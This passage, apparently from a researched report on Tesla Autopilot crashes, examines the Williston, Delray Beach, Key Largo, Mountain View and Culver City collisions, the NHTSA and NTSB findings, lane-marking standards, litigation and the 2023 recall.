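Both crashes therefore suggest that the triggering condition is a long vehicle crossing at roughly a right angle in front of a car at highway speed. The trailer's colour and the light may have made detection harder at Williston, but a system designed mainly to recognise the backs of vehicles could fail even without those factors.

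### NHTSA's finding of no defect

In January 2017 NHTSA closed its inquiry, which covered 43,781 cars, without identifying a defect. It had tested a Model S and a Mercedes C300 on a track. Both avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing in front. NHTSA also asked a dozen manufacturers about their emergency braking, and none said it was designed for crossing traffic. After the crash, Mobileye spokesman Dan Galves had told Electrek that current systems were for rear-end collisions, and that from 2018 Mobileye's systems would detect vehicles turning across the car's path.

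NHTSA reasoned that the systems had performed as designed, the situation the SOTIF standard later addressed. Tesla's emergency braking had an insufficiency of specification, because it had no requirement to brake for crossing vehicles. That gap reflected a performance limit. Engineers on a NHTSA-sponsored project had concluded in 2011 that emergency braking could not respond reliably to crossing vehicles, which test systems recognised "very late or not at all". They also expected that making the brakes more sensitive to such vehicles could cause more false activations.

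It is easier to fault Tesla for letting Autopilot run on roads where it would need to brake for cross traffic than for lacking that function, since nobody else had it either. The condition was foreseeable before the Williston crash. The 2011 findings were public, and BMW's manual told owners that its cruise control did not slow for cross traffic. Tesla's manual was less specific. Crossing lorries are not rare, either. In a 2014 study cited by the NTSB, straight crossings at junctions without signals were the second most costly of 17 types of crash involving heavy lorries.

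NHTSA found that Tesla's engineers had considered drivers who stopped paying attention, fell asleep or used Autopilot outside its preferred environment. It accepted Tesla's safeguards as adequate. It also reported that crashes severe enough to set off an airbag had fallen by almost 40% per mile after Tesla installed the steering function. That figure is weak evidence for Autopilot because it covers all miles before and after installation, whether or not the system was in use. Only about a third of the cars had any mileage from before installation. NHTSA added that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no defect existed.

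### The roads Autopilot was designed for

The NTSB concentrated on where drivers could use the system. Tesla told owners in its manual to use the steering function only on "highways and limited-access roads". A limited-access road, such as a motorway, has slip roads instead of junctions and therefore no crossing traffic. US-27A has junctions and private driveways, but drivers could still use Autopilot there.

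The software already distinguished between types of road. Earlier in the trip, on a road with no central divider, it had limited the car to 5 mph above the speed limit. It classed US-27A as a "preferred" road and would have allowed up to 90 mph. Tesla told NHTSA that it had designed the steering function for highways with a central divider and clear lane markings, which describes US-27A well. The manual and the software thus defined the operational design domain differently. The NTSB read the manual as excluding US-27A, but the software included it, even though the road had crossing traffic that the car could not reliably detect. This was also an insufficiency of specification, and correcting it did not require better sensors.

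In September 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers add safeguards to limit the use of systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for (H-17-41). A companion recommendation asked NHTSA to develop a way to check that the manufacturers had done so. The NTSB noted that cars could already use satellite positioning and maps to tell what kind of road they were on.

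Tesla did not respond to the report, according to a 2025 ruling in a lawsuit over a third Florida crash (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions*). In that lawsuit, Tesla argued that NHTSA had rejected the NTSB's recommendations. It also cited SAE guidance that the driver of a Level 2 car decides when and where to use the system.

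That is an accurate account of how Level 2 divides responsibility, but it does not explain why a manufacturer should let drivers use the system on roads it warns against. Experts for the plaintiffs testified that General Motors was already limiting its Super Cruise system to suitable roads. If so, such a limit was feasible, whatever the guidance required.

### What changed before Delray Beach

Between the crashes, in September 2016, Tesla released version 8 of its software, which shortened the time a driver could go without touching the wheel, locked out drivers who ignored repeated warnings, and gave the radar a larger role. In a post reproduced as Tech Insider's *Upgrading Autopilot*, Tesla described a way to reduce false alarms from signs and bridges. Its cars would record where such objects stood and compare when they would have braked with what the driver did. If drivers kept passing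 an object safely, the software could begin to ignore it.

In principle, this method should help with lorries. The software can learn to ignore a sign because many cars drive past it in the same place, but it would not have learned to ignore a crossing lorry that is there only once. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that month that the car would brake for any dense object, even one the camera did not recognise, and that "it could be a truck crossing the road".

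The Delray Beach car was newer still. It had eight cameras and Tesla's own vision software in place of Mobileye's chip, so it could not benefit from the detection of turning vehicles that Mobileye had promised. The car hit the trailer without slowing, so the changes did not protect this driver in the situation Musk had described. The crash does not show which sensor or piece of software failed.

Stricter monitoring of the driver would probably not have prevented this crash either. In version 8, the first warning at highway speed came after two minutes without hands on the wheel, or three if the car was following another. A United Nations regulation for lane-keeping systems, which the NTSB expected to take effect in 2018, set the limit at 15 seconds. In Delray Beach, the car had detected no hands on the wheel for only about eight seconds before the crash. A camera that tracked the driver's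 eyes might have triggered a warning sooner, but the driver would still have needed time to brake.

If Tesla had restricted Autopilot to limited-access roads, the driver could not have switched it on, because US-441 has a farm driveway with a stop sign at that point. The NTSB listed Tesla's failure to restrict the system as a contributing factor, along with NHTSA's failure to develop a way of verifying such restrictions. After Williston, the NTSB had criticised Autopilot's design only for letting the driver disengage from driving and misuse the system. By 2019 Tesla knew of a fatal crash with the same geometry and had an official recommendation on how to prevent another. A restriction might not have saved the driver, who could have been distracted even without Autopilot.

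In July 2023, another Tesla hit a lorry crossing a highway, this time in Fauquier County, Virginia, and the Tesla's driver died. The county sheriff's office later said Autopilot had been on and the car had been speeding. By then, Tesla had even more evidence of the hazard. It recalled Autopilot later that year after a separate NHTSA investigation, but according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, it still did not restrict the system to the roads it was designed for.

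### Key Largo: detected but not avoided

The lawsuit in that court concerned a crash on 25 April 2019, eight weeks after Delray Beach. George McGee was driving a 2019 Model S along Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Key Largo that ends at a T-junction. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran the stop sign at about 62 mph and hit the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

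According to the court's order, the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut itself off with only a visual alert. The car was then about 46 metres from the Tahoe, and stopping from 62 mph at 7 m/s² takes 55 metres even if braking starts immediately.

McGee was pressing the accelerator to go faster than 45 mph, the limit Autopilot set for itself on that road. A minute before the crash, the car displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he did so. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had also disabled emergency braking. One of the plaintiffs' experts, Mary Cummings, could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or it had failed independently. Another, Alan Moore, did not give a firm opinion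 that emergency braking should have activated.

Tesla argued that the warning and braking systems were meant only for a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a stationary one. If so, the specification was again insufficient, and better detection alone would not have stopped the car. Tesla's argument is hard to reconcile with Musk's 2016 statement about braking for any dense object.

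The 45 mph cap shows that the software had identified Card Sound Road as unsuitable for higher speeds, but it slowed the car and still steered it. McGee had also lost access to Autopilot for inattention 23 times in three months. He often got it back by pulling over, shifting into park and setting off again. Tesla's cars recorded this pattern, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

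McGee admitted that he had not been looking at the road and that watching it was his job. Moore accepted that McGee could have dropped his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot. The judge, Beth Bloom, nevertheless sent the design-defect claim to trial. She found enough evidence that Autopilot's design had made drivers complacent and that allowing its use outside its design domain was unreasonably dangerous. At that stage she had to view the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour, so she did not rule that they were right.

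On 1 August 2025 the jury found against Tesla, holding McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) puts the verdict at $243 million. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million and punitive damages were $200 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. In October 2025 Judge Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. In February 2026 she refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

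Tesla has appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August 2026. Several others filed briefs supporting Tesla that July. Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked the court to reject any duty on manufacturers to adopt non-standard features. That argument is the most relevant to the crashes described here, because a limit on where drivers can use Autopilot could count as such a feature.

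## Mountain View, 2018: faded lane lines and a highway gore area

On 23 March 2018, in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a 2017 Tesla Model X out of its lane and towards a concrete barrier. The driver was Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer. In the Williston and Delray Beach crashes, Autopilot kept each car in its lane and did not respond to a lorry crossing its path.

Huang was heading south on US-101 in the second lane from the left, beside the exit lane to State Route 85. Where the two lanes separate, white lines enclose a widening triangle of pavement, the gore area, with the barrier at its far end. At 9:27 am the Model X entered the gore area and hit the crash cushion in front of the barrier at about 71 mph, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*. Two other cars then collided with it, and its battery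 caught fire. Bystanders pulled Huang out, but he died in hospital.

US-101 is a limited-access highway at the crash site, the kind of road Tesla's manual recommended for Autopilot. Limiting Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, as the NTSB had urged after the Williston crash, would not have kept Huang from using it there.

### The last ten seconds

Autopilot had been on continuously for almost 19 minutes. The timeline below comes from the car's log, as reported in *Tesla crash* (Wagman, 2020), an account of the NTSB's findings.

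| Seconds before impact | Distance to the crash cushion | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 | – | Follows a car about 25 m ahead, with the cruise control set to 75 mph |
| 5.9 | 171 m | Steers left towards the gore area, with no hands detected on the wheel |
| About 5 | – | Loses the lane lines, then follows lines leading into the gore area |
| 3.9 | 114 m | No longer detects a car ahead and starts to accelerate from 61.9 mph |
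| 3.5 | – | Tracks the lines on both sides of the gore area, nearly centred between them |
| 0 | 0 | Hits the crash cushion at 70.8 mph |

The acceleration was normal behaviour for adaptive cruise control. The system had slowed the Tesla to match the car in front. When it no longer detected that car, probably because the Tesla was leaving the car's lane, it returned to the speed Huang had set. Speeding up from 61.9 to 70.8 mph raised the energy of the impact by about 31%.

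The car gave no collision warning, and its automatic emergency braking did not activate. Huang neither braked nor steered. A driver who saw the hazard 3.9 seconds before impact, took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 7 m/s² would have stopped in about 96 metres, 18 metres before the point of impact. Steering back into the lane would have been easier than stopping.

Huang was probably not watching the road. A game was open in the foreground on his phone, although the data could not show how engaged he was with it. Wagman (2020) reports in *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?* that during the final stretch of Autopilot use, the car detected no hands on the wheel 34.4% of the time and gave two visual alerts and one audible alert.

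### How software finds a lane in the paint

A lane-keeping system infers the lane from marks on the road. Its software searches the camera image for long, narrow strips that contrast with the pavement, fits a curve to each one and estimates how likely each is to be a real lane line. It then usually steers toward the midpoint between the best left and right lines. If it loses one line, it can keep a fixed distance from the other, briefly extend the last good estimate, or follow the car ahead.

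Gore areas can be hard to distinguish from lanes because they also have a line on each side. The two lines start at a point and spread apart until they are exactly one lane's width apart. A human driver sees where the lines started and that they lead to a barrier, but software that looks mainly for a pair of lines may mistake the gore area for a lane.

An example shows how one worn line can start the error. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Tesla's software. Suppose the true lane is 3.6 metres wide, and the software ignores any line with a confidence below 0.5 and uses the nearest remaining line on each side.

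| Line | Start of the split | Farther on |
|---|---|---|
| Left edge of the gore area | 3.0 m to the left, confidence 0.8 | 1.7 m to the left, confidence 0.8 |
| Right edge of the gore area, which is also the left edge of the true lane | 1.8 m to the left, confidence 0.3 | 1.7 m to the right, confidence 0.8 |
| Right edge of the true lane | 1.8 m to the right, confidence 0.9 | 5.3 m to the right, confidence 0.7 |

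At the start of the split, the car is in the middle of its lane, but the software ignores the worn left line and uses the bright line beyond it as the left edge. The lane therefore seems to be 4.8 metres wide, with its centre 0.6 metres to the left of the car, and the car steers left. Farther on, the paint is in better condition and the car is inside the gore area. The nearest lines now form what looks like a lane 3.4 metres wide, with the car exactly in the middle. The software detects both lines with high confidence and measures no offset to correct.

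In the Mountain View log, the system detected a "high-confidence" line on the car's right 3.5 seconds before impact. That line separated Huang's lane from the gore area, and the car was in the gore area.

It is less clear why the car first steered left. It began doing so about a second before it lost the lane lines, so losing them does not explain the first movement. It may already have been misplacing the left line, or the car ahead may have influenced it. NTSB staff said they could not pinpoint the reason, but thought that faded lines, bright sunshine and the car ahead had probably all contributed. The triggering condition is therefore best described as a left-hand exit with worn lines at the start of its gore area, possibly made worse by the sun and the traffic.

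### The weaknesses in Autopilot

Misreading the lines was a performance insufficiency because Autopilot was supposed to keep the car in its lane, and its vision software could not do so on this stretch of road. After the crash, Tesla changed that software to recognise poor and faded markings better and estimate the road's shape more accurately.

During the Williston inquiry, Tesla had told NHTSA that it designed the steering function for highways with clear lane markings, which implies that it knew unclear markings could be a problem. Tesla also described Autopilot as a "beta" product, still under test. Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, said that if a system has known bugs, "it's probably pretty foreseeable that somebody's going to have a problem with it".

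The failure to brake was a separate weakness, because a car should not accelerate into a barrier even if it has mistaken a gore area for a lane. Tesla later added a function that uses the cameras to find where the drivable road ends. It sounds a chime and brakes hard for some objects it cannot identify. This suggests that the earlier specification was too narrow, since it gave the car no response to a solid object that it did not recognise as a vehicle.

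The new function can warn up to 2.5 seconds before a collision. At that point the Model X was travelling at about 65 mph, roughly 76 metres from the crash cushion. In the best case, with a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², it would have needed about 75 metres to stop. According to Wagman, the function is mainly meant to alert drivers and make impacts less severe, and Tesla did not expect it to prevent every crash at highway speed.

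Tesla also shortened the time before a hands-off warning when the system has no valid lane line and no car to follow, or when it detects an unusual line. This might have helped Huang, but only briefly, because the system was without lane lines for about a second and a half and still detected a car ahead for most of that time. Its confidence in the lane lines then recovered.

### Earlier warnings at the same place

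Huang's family told investigators that Autopilot had steered towards the same place "many times" on his way to work and that he had to take over to stay in his lane. He had told his wife and his brother about it. The car's data confirm that it happened both four days and several weeks before the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Autopilot in Spotlight in New NTSB Reports on Crashes* (2020).

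Investigators reported that in the earlier event, at about 9:31 am on 27 February, Autopilot turned the steering wheel 6 degrees towards the gore area, and two seconds later the wheel turned back 1.3 degrees. The car detected Huang's hands on the wheel that time. Both this event and the crash happened on his morning commute, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the sun from that of the paint. But they show that the error was repeatable, so a test drive past the exit could have revealed it.

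It is less certain that Tesla knew about this exit. Two weeks before the crash, Huang took the car to a service centre because a navigation fault was preventing the cruise control from working. Palo Alto Online's *New documents show man killed in fiery Tesla crash reported problems* (2020) reports that the service adviser could not reproduce the fault and did not remember whether Huang had mentioned the gore area. The log was on a memory card inside the car, so it helped investigators after the crash but did not itself alert Tesla.

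Huang knew about the problem, which makes his inattention harder to understand and supports the NTSB's finding that he relied too much on the automation. The NTSB concluded in its probable cause that Autopilot steered into the gore area because of "system limitations" and that Huang did not respond because he was distracted. It listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. Huang's family sued Tesla, which settled on confidential terms in April 2024, before trial.

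### Why the impact was fatal

A crash cushion telescopes when a car hits it, which spreads the stop over a longer distance. The average deceleration is *v*²/2*d*, where *v* is the impact speed and *d* the stopping distance, so doubling the distance halves the deceleration. The cushion at the gore area could not telescope when Huang's car hit it because a Toyota Prius had crushed it 11 days earlier.

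The Prius had hit the cushion at more than 75 mph, faster than the Tesla. The Prius driver survived with a fractured finger and a small tear in the lining of the aorta. Although the two cars were different, this is strong evidence that a working cushion would have made the Tesla crash much less severe. The Almanac, a local newspaper, reports that the NTSB thought Huang would probably have survived if one had been in place.

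NTSB's *Addressing Systemic Problems Related to the Timely Repair of Traffic Safety Hardware* (2019) explains why nobody had replaced the damaged crash cushion. The California Highway Patrol attended the Prius crash but did not report the damage to Caltrans, the state transport department. Two Caltrans workers noticed the damage eight days later and put out cones and a barricade. Their supervisor then had to find a replacement and get permission to use it, during staff shortages and storm patrols. Caltrans installed the new cushion three days after Huang's death.

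These delays explain the severity of the crash, but not why the car left its lane. Huang might have survived if the crash cushion had been working, but Autopilot would still have made the same error.

Human drivers evidently had trouble with this exit too, and Caltrans had records of it. The agency had repaired the cushion more than twice as often as any other left-exit cushion in its San Francisco Bay Area district. Vehicles had struck it at least five times in the three years before Huang's crash, and one of those crashes, in November 2015, was fatal. The cushion was out of order then too, after a collision more than 45 days earlier. Another vehicle hit it in May 2018, two months after Huang's crash.

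### Other gore areas, merges and work zones

A bus driver without lane-keeping software had made a similar error elsewhere on the same highway. In January 2016, a motorcoach hit a crash cushion in another gore area on US-101, in San Jose, early in the morning and in moderate to heavy rain. The cushion had lacked its reflective marker since a crash 44 days earlier, and the NTSB found that the missing marker contributed to the collision. ABC7 News also reported similarities between Huang's crash and an earlier Tesla crash in September.

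Road tests suggest that some cars still have trouble with lane splits and merges. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed recordings from more than 60 car models, including over 200 hours of driving in Florida. Where lines disappeared at ramps and merges, some cars followed the wrong line. A Hyundai Ioniq 5 drifted 0.4 metres to the left at a merge, and its lane keeping then switched off. A Ford Mustang Mach-E stayed centred where a lane split off. The researchers suspect that the Ford follows whichever line is not changing. In the numerical example above, that rule would have kept the car in its lane, 1.8 metres from the good line on its right.

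Work zones can create the same ambiguity, because the old lines may remain visible beside the new ones. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a set of test questions for driving models, includes a Chinese work zone with cones and old markings, where the correct response is to follow the temporary markings. *WZPlanner* (2026) notes that lanes and ramps may shift in ways that maps do not show, and calls safe navigation through work zones an open problem. It reports 891 deaths in US work zones in 2022, but that figure covers all traffic, so little can be concluded from it about automation. Robotaxis have also driven into closed freeway lanes, although handling cones and closures involves more than reading lane paint.

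### How much worn paint matters

Wang and colleagues found that lane keeping works well in good conditions, keeping cars within about 0.2 metres of the lane's centre. They counted a drift of more than 0.25 metres as a deviation, and a drift of more than 0.65 metres or any disengagement as a critical failure. The failures most often involved faded lines, low contrast between paint and pavement, and sharp curves. In one recording, on pale concrete with white lines, a car drifted 0.4 metres right and then 0.8 metres left as a large truck was passing on the left.

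Difficult conditions can become serious when they combine. *OpenLKA* (2025), which describes the dataset behind this analysis, reports that lane keeping becomes less stable when worn paint coincides with a lane transition, or when rain or glare coincides with poor contrast. The Mountain View crash site probably had worn paint, a lane split and bright sun at the same time.

*Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, gives a more cautious estimate of the effect of wear. It examined 39,800 seconds of driving in 13 models from Toyota, Hyundai and Honda, but none from Tesla, using an independent camera system to judge how readable the lines were.

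| Lane markings | Share of seconds in which the independent system had low confidence |
|---|---|
| Clear | 8% |
| Faded | 13% |
| Low contrast | 18% |
| Hidden from view, for example by traffic or snow | 24% |

After Yang and colleagues adjusted for speed, curvature, traffic and other conditions, the odds of low confidence were still about 30% higher on faded lines and on low-contrast lines, but neither difference was statistically significant. The raw percentages therefore do not isolate the effect of paint. The evidence on rain is weaker still, with odds 18% higher on wet roads and a margin of error that includes no effect.

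The study mainly examined whether a car alerts its driver when it cannot detect the lane. Most cars show lane detection on the dashboard. Yang and colleagues estimate that the display showed a lost lane in only 47% of the seconds when the lines were hard to read. The figure was about 45% for Toyota and Hyundai but 79% for Honda, so much better reporting seems possible. In half of the longer episodes of low confidence, the display never indicated a problem.

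Those silent periods coincided with poorer lane keeping. The car moved more than 50 centimetres sideways within three seconds in 46% of cases where the display showed a detected lane, the independent system had low confidence and the driver was not steering. When the independent system was confident, the figure was 6%. Some of the difference may be measurement error, since the sideways position came from the same camera system that was having trouble with the lines. The recordings were also selected for difficult driving, so such moments should be rarer in ordinary use.

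A display that accurately showed the system's confidence would be useful, but it would not have helped Huang. Such a display can alert a driver when confidence is low, but in the last 3.5 seconds before the Mountain View crash, the system's confidence was high even though its output was wrong.

### Better paint or more tolerant cars

The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) issued a minimum standard for road markings in *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2022), 30 years after Congress ordered one. The standard covers retroreflectivity, which is how much headlamp light a line sends back towards the driver. Lines along roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more should return at least 50 millicandelas per square metre per lux. For limits of 70 mph or more, FHWA recommends 100. Authorities may exempt roads with fewer than 6,000 vehicles a day and lines that street lighting makes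 adequately visible.

Authorities had until 6 September 2026 to adopt a method for maintaining these levels. The rule sets no deadline for repainting lines that fall short. The American Traffic Safety Services Association, which represents the road-safety industry, wanted a six-year deadline for bringing lines up to standard and a minimum of 175 on all roads with limits above 35 mph. Its members include companies that would sell more paint under these proposals. State highway officials asked for an extra year to adopt a method, and some worried about cost and legal liability.

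FHWA estimates that the rule would cost about $29 million a year nationwide and pay for itself by saving three lives annually. That makes it cheap, though FHWA concedes that research linking retroreflectivity to crashes has had mixed results. FHWA also expects better lines to help driver assistance systems, but it based the minimum retroreflectivity on the needs of older human drivers at night.

Huang crashed in sunshine, when a camera depends on the contrast between paint and pavement. A line can reflect headlamps well and still be hard to see against pale concrete by day. The speed limit on his stretch of US-101 was 65 mph, so only the lower retroreflectivity minimum would apply there today. An authority can still comply when an isolated stretch of line has deteriorated abnormally, provided it takes reasonable steps to restore it. A worn line at one exit could easily qualify for this exception.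 The minimum doesn't cover the chevrons and cross-hatching that can mark a gore area as off-limits, according to AsphaltPro's *FHWA's Minimum Retroreflectivity Standards Now In Place*.

The national manual on road markings now addresses automation. According to *SAGE* (2026), it notes that driving systems perform poorly with inconsistent markings and recommends continuous lines where work zones shift a lane. A revision in March 2026 made only technical corrections. In November the US Government Accountability Office published *Traffic Control Devices Manual*, in which selected practitioners reported never or rarely deviating from the federal standards. This is reassuring about road design, but lines that followed the manual when new can still be faint several years later.

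Cheaper inspection could help authorities find faded lane lines. *Deep Learning-Based Road Lane Quality Assessment from Egocentric Dashcam Video* (2026) offers open-source tools that score the contrast and continuity of lines in smartphone video. Cars with lane keeping could in principle also assess lines, since they already estimate how well they detect each one.

Wang and colleagues argue for durable, high-contrast lane markings, especially on rural roads, and for systems that adapt better when markings are poor. The NTSB wanted Caltrans to repair its safety hardware on time, and it asked NHTSA to test collision avoidance more widely and to examine whether Autopilot's limits posed an unreasonable risk.

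Better lane paint is worth having because it helps every driver, including those with no automation. But safe lane keeping cannot depend on it, because snowploughs, roadworks and ordinary wear will always leave some lines in poor condition. A manufacturer that sells lane keeping for public highways has to design for those lines and make sure the car brakes for a barrier when it misreads them.

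## Emergency vehicles with flashing lights

Two months before the Mountain View crash, another Tesla on Autopilot sped up towards an obstacle after the vehicle ahead left the lane. At 8:40 am on 22 January 2018, a 2014 Model S was heading south in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. A fire engine was parked diagonally across the lane and a police car was on the shoulder, both with emergency lights flashing, because of a collision on the other side of the freeway. The Tesla hit the back of the fire engine at about 31 mph. No one was in the fire engine, and the Tesla's driver reported no injuries.

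Over the next four years, at least 15 more Teslas on Autopilot hit vehicles at emergency or roadwork scenes. The evidence that flashing lights helped cause these crashes is weaker than it first looks.

### The cut-out in Culver City

The Tesla had been following a large SUV or pickup, which changed lanes and revealed the fire engine. Engineers call this a cut-out. The timings below come from the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*.

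| Seconds before impact | Tesla's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 8 | Rises from 9 to 18 mph | Follows one vehicle at a distance of 9 to 14 m |
| 7 to 4 | 21 mph | Follows a second vehicle, which is slowing; the gap shrinks from 45 to 33 m |
| 4 to 3 | About 21 mph | The second vehicle moves to the right, revealing the engine |
| 3 to 0.5 | Rising | Detects no vehicle ahead and accelerates towards the set speed of 80 mph |
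| 0.49 | About 29 mph (estimate) | Detects a stationary object and warns the driver |
| 0 | 30.9 mph | Hits the engine |

If the acceleration was steady, the Tesla was about 35 metres from the engine when it began to speed up. It could have stopped from 21 mph in 11 metres by braking at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have needed about 25 metres, allowing for the speed the car gained while they reacted. When the warning came, less than 7 metres remained. Braking at 7 m/s² from that instant would have cut the impact speed to about 20 mph, but the automatic emergency braking did not activate.

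The cruise control accelerated because it had no vehicle to follow, as it later did in Huang's car. This behavior is an insufficiency of specification, because a lead vehicle leaving the lane is poor evidence that the lane is clear. Drivers often change lanes because something is blocking theirs. Holding the speed steady for a few seconds after the lead vehicle left would have given the Tesla another 0.7 seconds to detect the fire engine. Even if the Tesla had still failed to detect it, the impact would have had less than half the energy.

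The late detection was a performance insufficiency. Tesla told the NTSB that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent classification. The car had the same generation of hardware as the one in Williston, whose camera chip relied on images of vehicles from behind. A fire engine parked diagonally shows part of its back and part of its side, which may have delayed a match. Investigators had no data from the camera, so this explanation remains a guess.

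Tesla's manual warned that the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle, especially above 50 mph and after a cut-out, when the vehicle ahead moves out of the lane. The crash happened well below that speed. In ISO 21448 terms, this was a known hazardous scenario, and Tesla left the driver to handle it. Other manufacturers had similar trouble. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, included cut-outs in a preliminary evaluation of ten car models in 2018. According to the NTSB, several models performed inadequately when approaching a stationary vehicle, even without a cut-out.

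The driver in Culver City was supervising Autopilot poorly. He had coffee and a bagel with him, and a witness saw him apparently looking down at a phone or another device. Autopilot had detected his hands on the wheel for only 78 seconds in 29 minutes of use, and not at all in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds. Below 25 mph, that version of the software waited ten minutes before giving a hands-off warning. Tesla had reduced the wait to two minutes by August 2019, when the NTSB published its findings. The NTSB listed the probable cause as the driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, his use of the system against Tesla's guidance, and a design that let him disengage from driving.

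### From eleven crashes to a recall

NHTSA opened investigation PE21-020 in August 2021. Its *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists 11 crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes. The crashes killed one person and injured 17. Most happened after dark, at scenes marked with vehicle lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board.

In June 2022 the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA22-002. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) describes the 16 crashes it had identified by then, including some in which the Tesla hit a road-maintenance truck. All 16 happened on controlled-access highways, the kind of road Tesla recommended for Autopilot. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. At 65 mph a car covers about 230 metres in that time, and an attentive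 driver can stop in about 105 metres.

In most of these crashes, the car detected something and sounded the collision warning, but too late to prevent the impact. Emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact.

Investigators had detailed data on the driver for 11 of the crashes. All 11 drivers had their hands on the wheel, yet none took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Four had received no alert during that stretch of Autopilot use. Tesla's software checked for hands on the wheel, and these drivers could pass that check without watching the road.

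Before closing EA22-002 in April 2024, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use. The categories below come from NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

| Category | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of control on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
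| Driver unintentionally overrode the steering while the cruise control stayed on | 111 | 0 |
| Full Self-Driving Beta in use | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Unrelated to Autopilot, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
| Not enough information | 131 | 4 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

The first category includes the crashes at emergency scenes, but also many others, such as the March 2023 crash in North Carolina in which a Tesla seriously injured a child getting off a school bus, and the fatal collision with a crossing lorry in Virginia that July. NHTSA does not say how many of the 211 crashes happened at emergency scenes.

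In 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. It was visible for at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in 8. At 70 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 3.7 seconds of warning to stop in time. By that measure, braking alone could have prevented the 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, and some of the 42 in which it was visible for two to five.

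Few of these drivers used the time they had to react. In 82% of the 135 incidents where NHTSA could examine the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

NHTSA concluded that Tesla had paired weak driver monitoring with a system that let drivers use it too freely. In its closing summary, the agency described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Under ISO 21448, this would mainly be a problem of foreseeable indirect misuse. NHTSA's conclusion is well supported but incomplete, because the inquiry began with cars that did not stop for parked emergency vehicles, and the closing analysis does not explain why the cars failed to detect them in time. The agency said only that such hazards were beyond Autopilot's capabilities.

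Tesla filed recall 23V-838 in December 2023, covering about 2 million cars. According to Teslarati, a Tesla news site, the software update made visual alerts more prominent and made the steering function simpler to switch on and off. It also added checks on the driver outside controlled-access highways and near traffic controls, and suspended the function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. These measures all concern the driver, and the extra checks outside controlled-access highways would not have applied to any of the 16 crashes. By January 2026, 98.8% of the cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

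NHTSA closed EA22-002 and, on the same day, opened a new inquiry, RQ24-009, into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update. It also says that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

When NHTSA tested cars with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). That result is less informative about cars whose camera has a clear view of the driver. As of December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have published a decision to close or upgrade RQ24-009, so it is probably still open after more than two and a half years.

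### Which part of the scene was the triggering condition

A fire engine blocking a lane at night differs from an ordinary road scene in several ways at once, and NHTSA's early questions to Tesla covered these differences separately. In a letter of 31 August 2021, NHTSA (2021) asked how Autopilot detected flashing lights, flares, cones, reflective vests and vehicles parked at an angle, and how low light affected detection. The agency's later summaries do not include Tesla's answers.

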